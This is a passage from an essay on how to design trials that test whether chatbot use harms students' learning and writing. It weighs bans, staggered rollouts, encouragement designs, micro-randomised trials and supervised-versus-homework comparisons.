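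The AI models being studied also go out of date. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment used GPT-4o in spring 2025, and the paper came out in July 2026. In a year-long trial, researchers would have to either keep one model, which students would soon find worse than the free ones, or let it change, which would mean the September and June results were for different tools.

Even a large trial can be hard to interpret if the two groups got different teaching. If one class gets ChatGPT and a new workshop on revision, and the other gets neither, the workshop could explain the result. *Color Me Confounded* reports that comparisons favouring ChatGPT over a control group often involved different teaching, or described the lessons too briefly to tell. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues, in *ChatGPT in Education*, make a similar complaint about the studies in a well-known meta-analysis.

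### Why nobody keeps a class off AI for a year

The simplest trial would randomly assign students to a year with or without chatbots. Many students would refuse, or agree and then quietly use AI anyway. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it paid experienced programmers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The pay, which was lower than in METR's earlier study, also put people off, but students in a year-long trial would probably get much less.

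A randomised trial raises an ethical problem because it could disadvantage either group. Students without AI might miss out on useful teaching, as the cover-letter experiments suggest, while students with AI might learn less, as the Chinese pupils did. That uncertainty is the usual justification for randomising. The trial would still be unfair if take-home work counted towards students' grades, because those with AI would probably get higher marks for it. Grading only supervised work would remove most of that advantage, and the university could offer the control group the same tools and teaching after the trial.

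Enforcing a ban would mean monitoring students' own laptops. Fan proposes collecting chatbot logs with consent. To make this more acceptable, Fan suggests letting students refuse without academic penalty, giving researchers rather than teachers control of the data, and not using it for decisions about individuals. These conditions would also improve the data, since students who fear a misconduct hearing will hide what they do.

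### Designs that need no ban

A university with 12 writing classes could draw lots so that four get a chatbot and lessons on using it in September, four in January and four in April. Everyone would write a story under supervision at the start and end of each term. In December, the first four classes would have had a term of AI and the other eight would officially have had none. Strömberg and colleagues also relied on different starting dates, but their pupils chose when to start, so the comparison assumes that users' marks would otherwise have followed the same trend as non-users'. Drawing lots removes the need for that assumption.

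The drawback is that every class has AI after April, so students with AI can be compared with students without it for at most about seven months, but the full loss on Chinese entrance exams took about two years to appear. Twelve classes are also too few to detect a modest effect, so several universities would have to take part.

A trial could also vary encouragement instead of access. Every student may use AI, but a randomly chosen half get reminders and ungraded exercises that encourage them to draft alone. Some will ignore the advice, so the groups will differ less than under a ban and the trial will need more people, but students will have less reason to drop out or lie about using AI. The test still has to take place in a supervised room, as Contractor and Reyes's second session did.

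*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses a design that suits small classes. Its 25 students practised for five weeks and were randomised repeatedly instead of once each. Comparing students with themselves gives far more information per person, but it works best for effects that fade before the next session. If a chatbot slowly weakens someone's plotting, the damage carries over into the sessions without AI, and the two conditions look alike.

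*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used ten years of ordinary coursework records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. Among students working under supervision, learning times for the two kinds of problem did not diverge, so a general improvement in efficiency is unlikely to explain the fall.

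Creative writing has no obvious equivalent of a graph problem, since a chatbot can write almost any story. Schools could instead compare work written at home with work written in an exam hall. If home marks rose after 2022 and exam marks stayed level, that would suggest AI had improved the homework without changing what pupils could do alone. A fall in exam marks would be more worrying, though examiners may adjust their standards from year to year. To avoid this problem, a researcher could shuffle old and new exam stories, type them in the same format, and have the same readers mark them without knowing the dates.

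The most useful material for studying a single student is their own earlier work, as long as they wrote it under supervision. Stories written at home may have had AI help, so they can't show what the student could do alone. Students also improve as they get older, so a researcher would have to compare how fast heavy and light users improve. If students wrote three supervised stories at the start of a degree and three at the end, markers could judge whether each student had improved, and stylometry could measure how far their voice had shifted. A university that collected the first three this year would have a baseline for any later study of its students.
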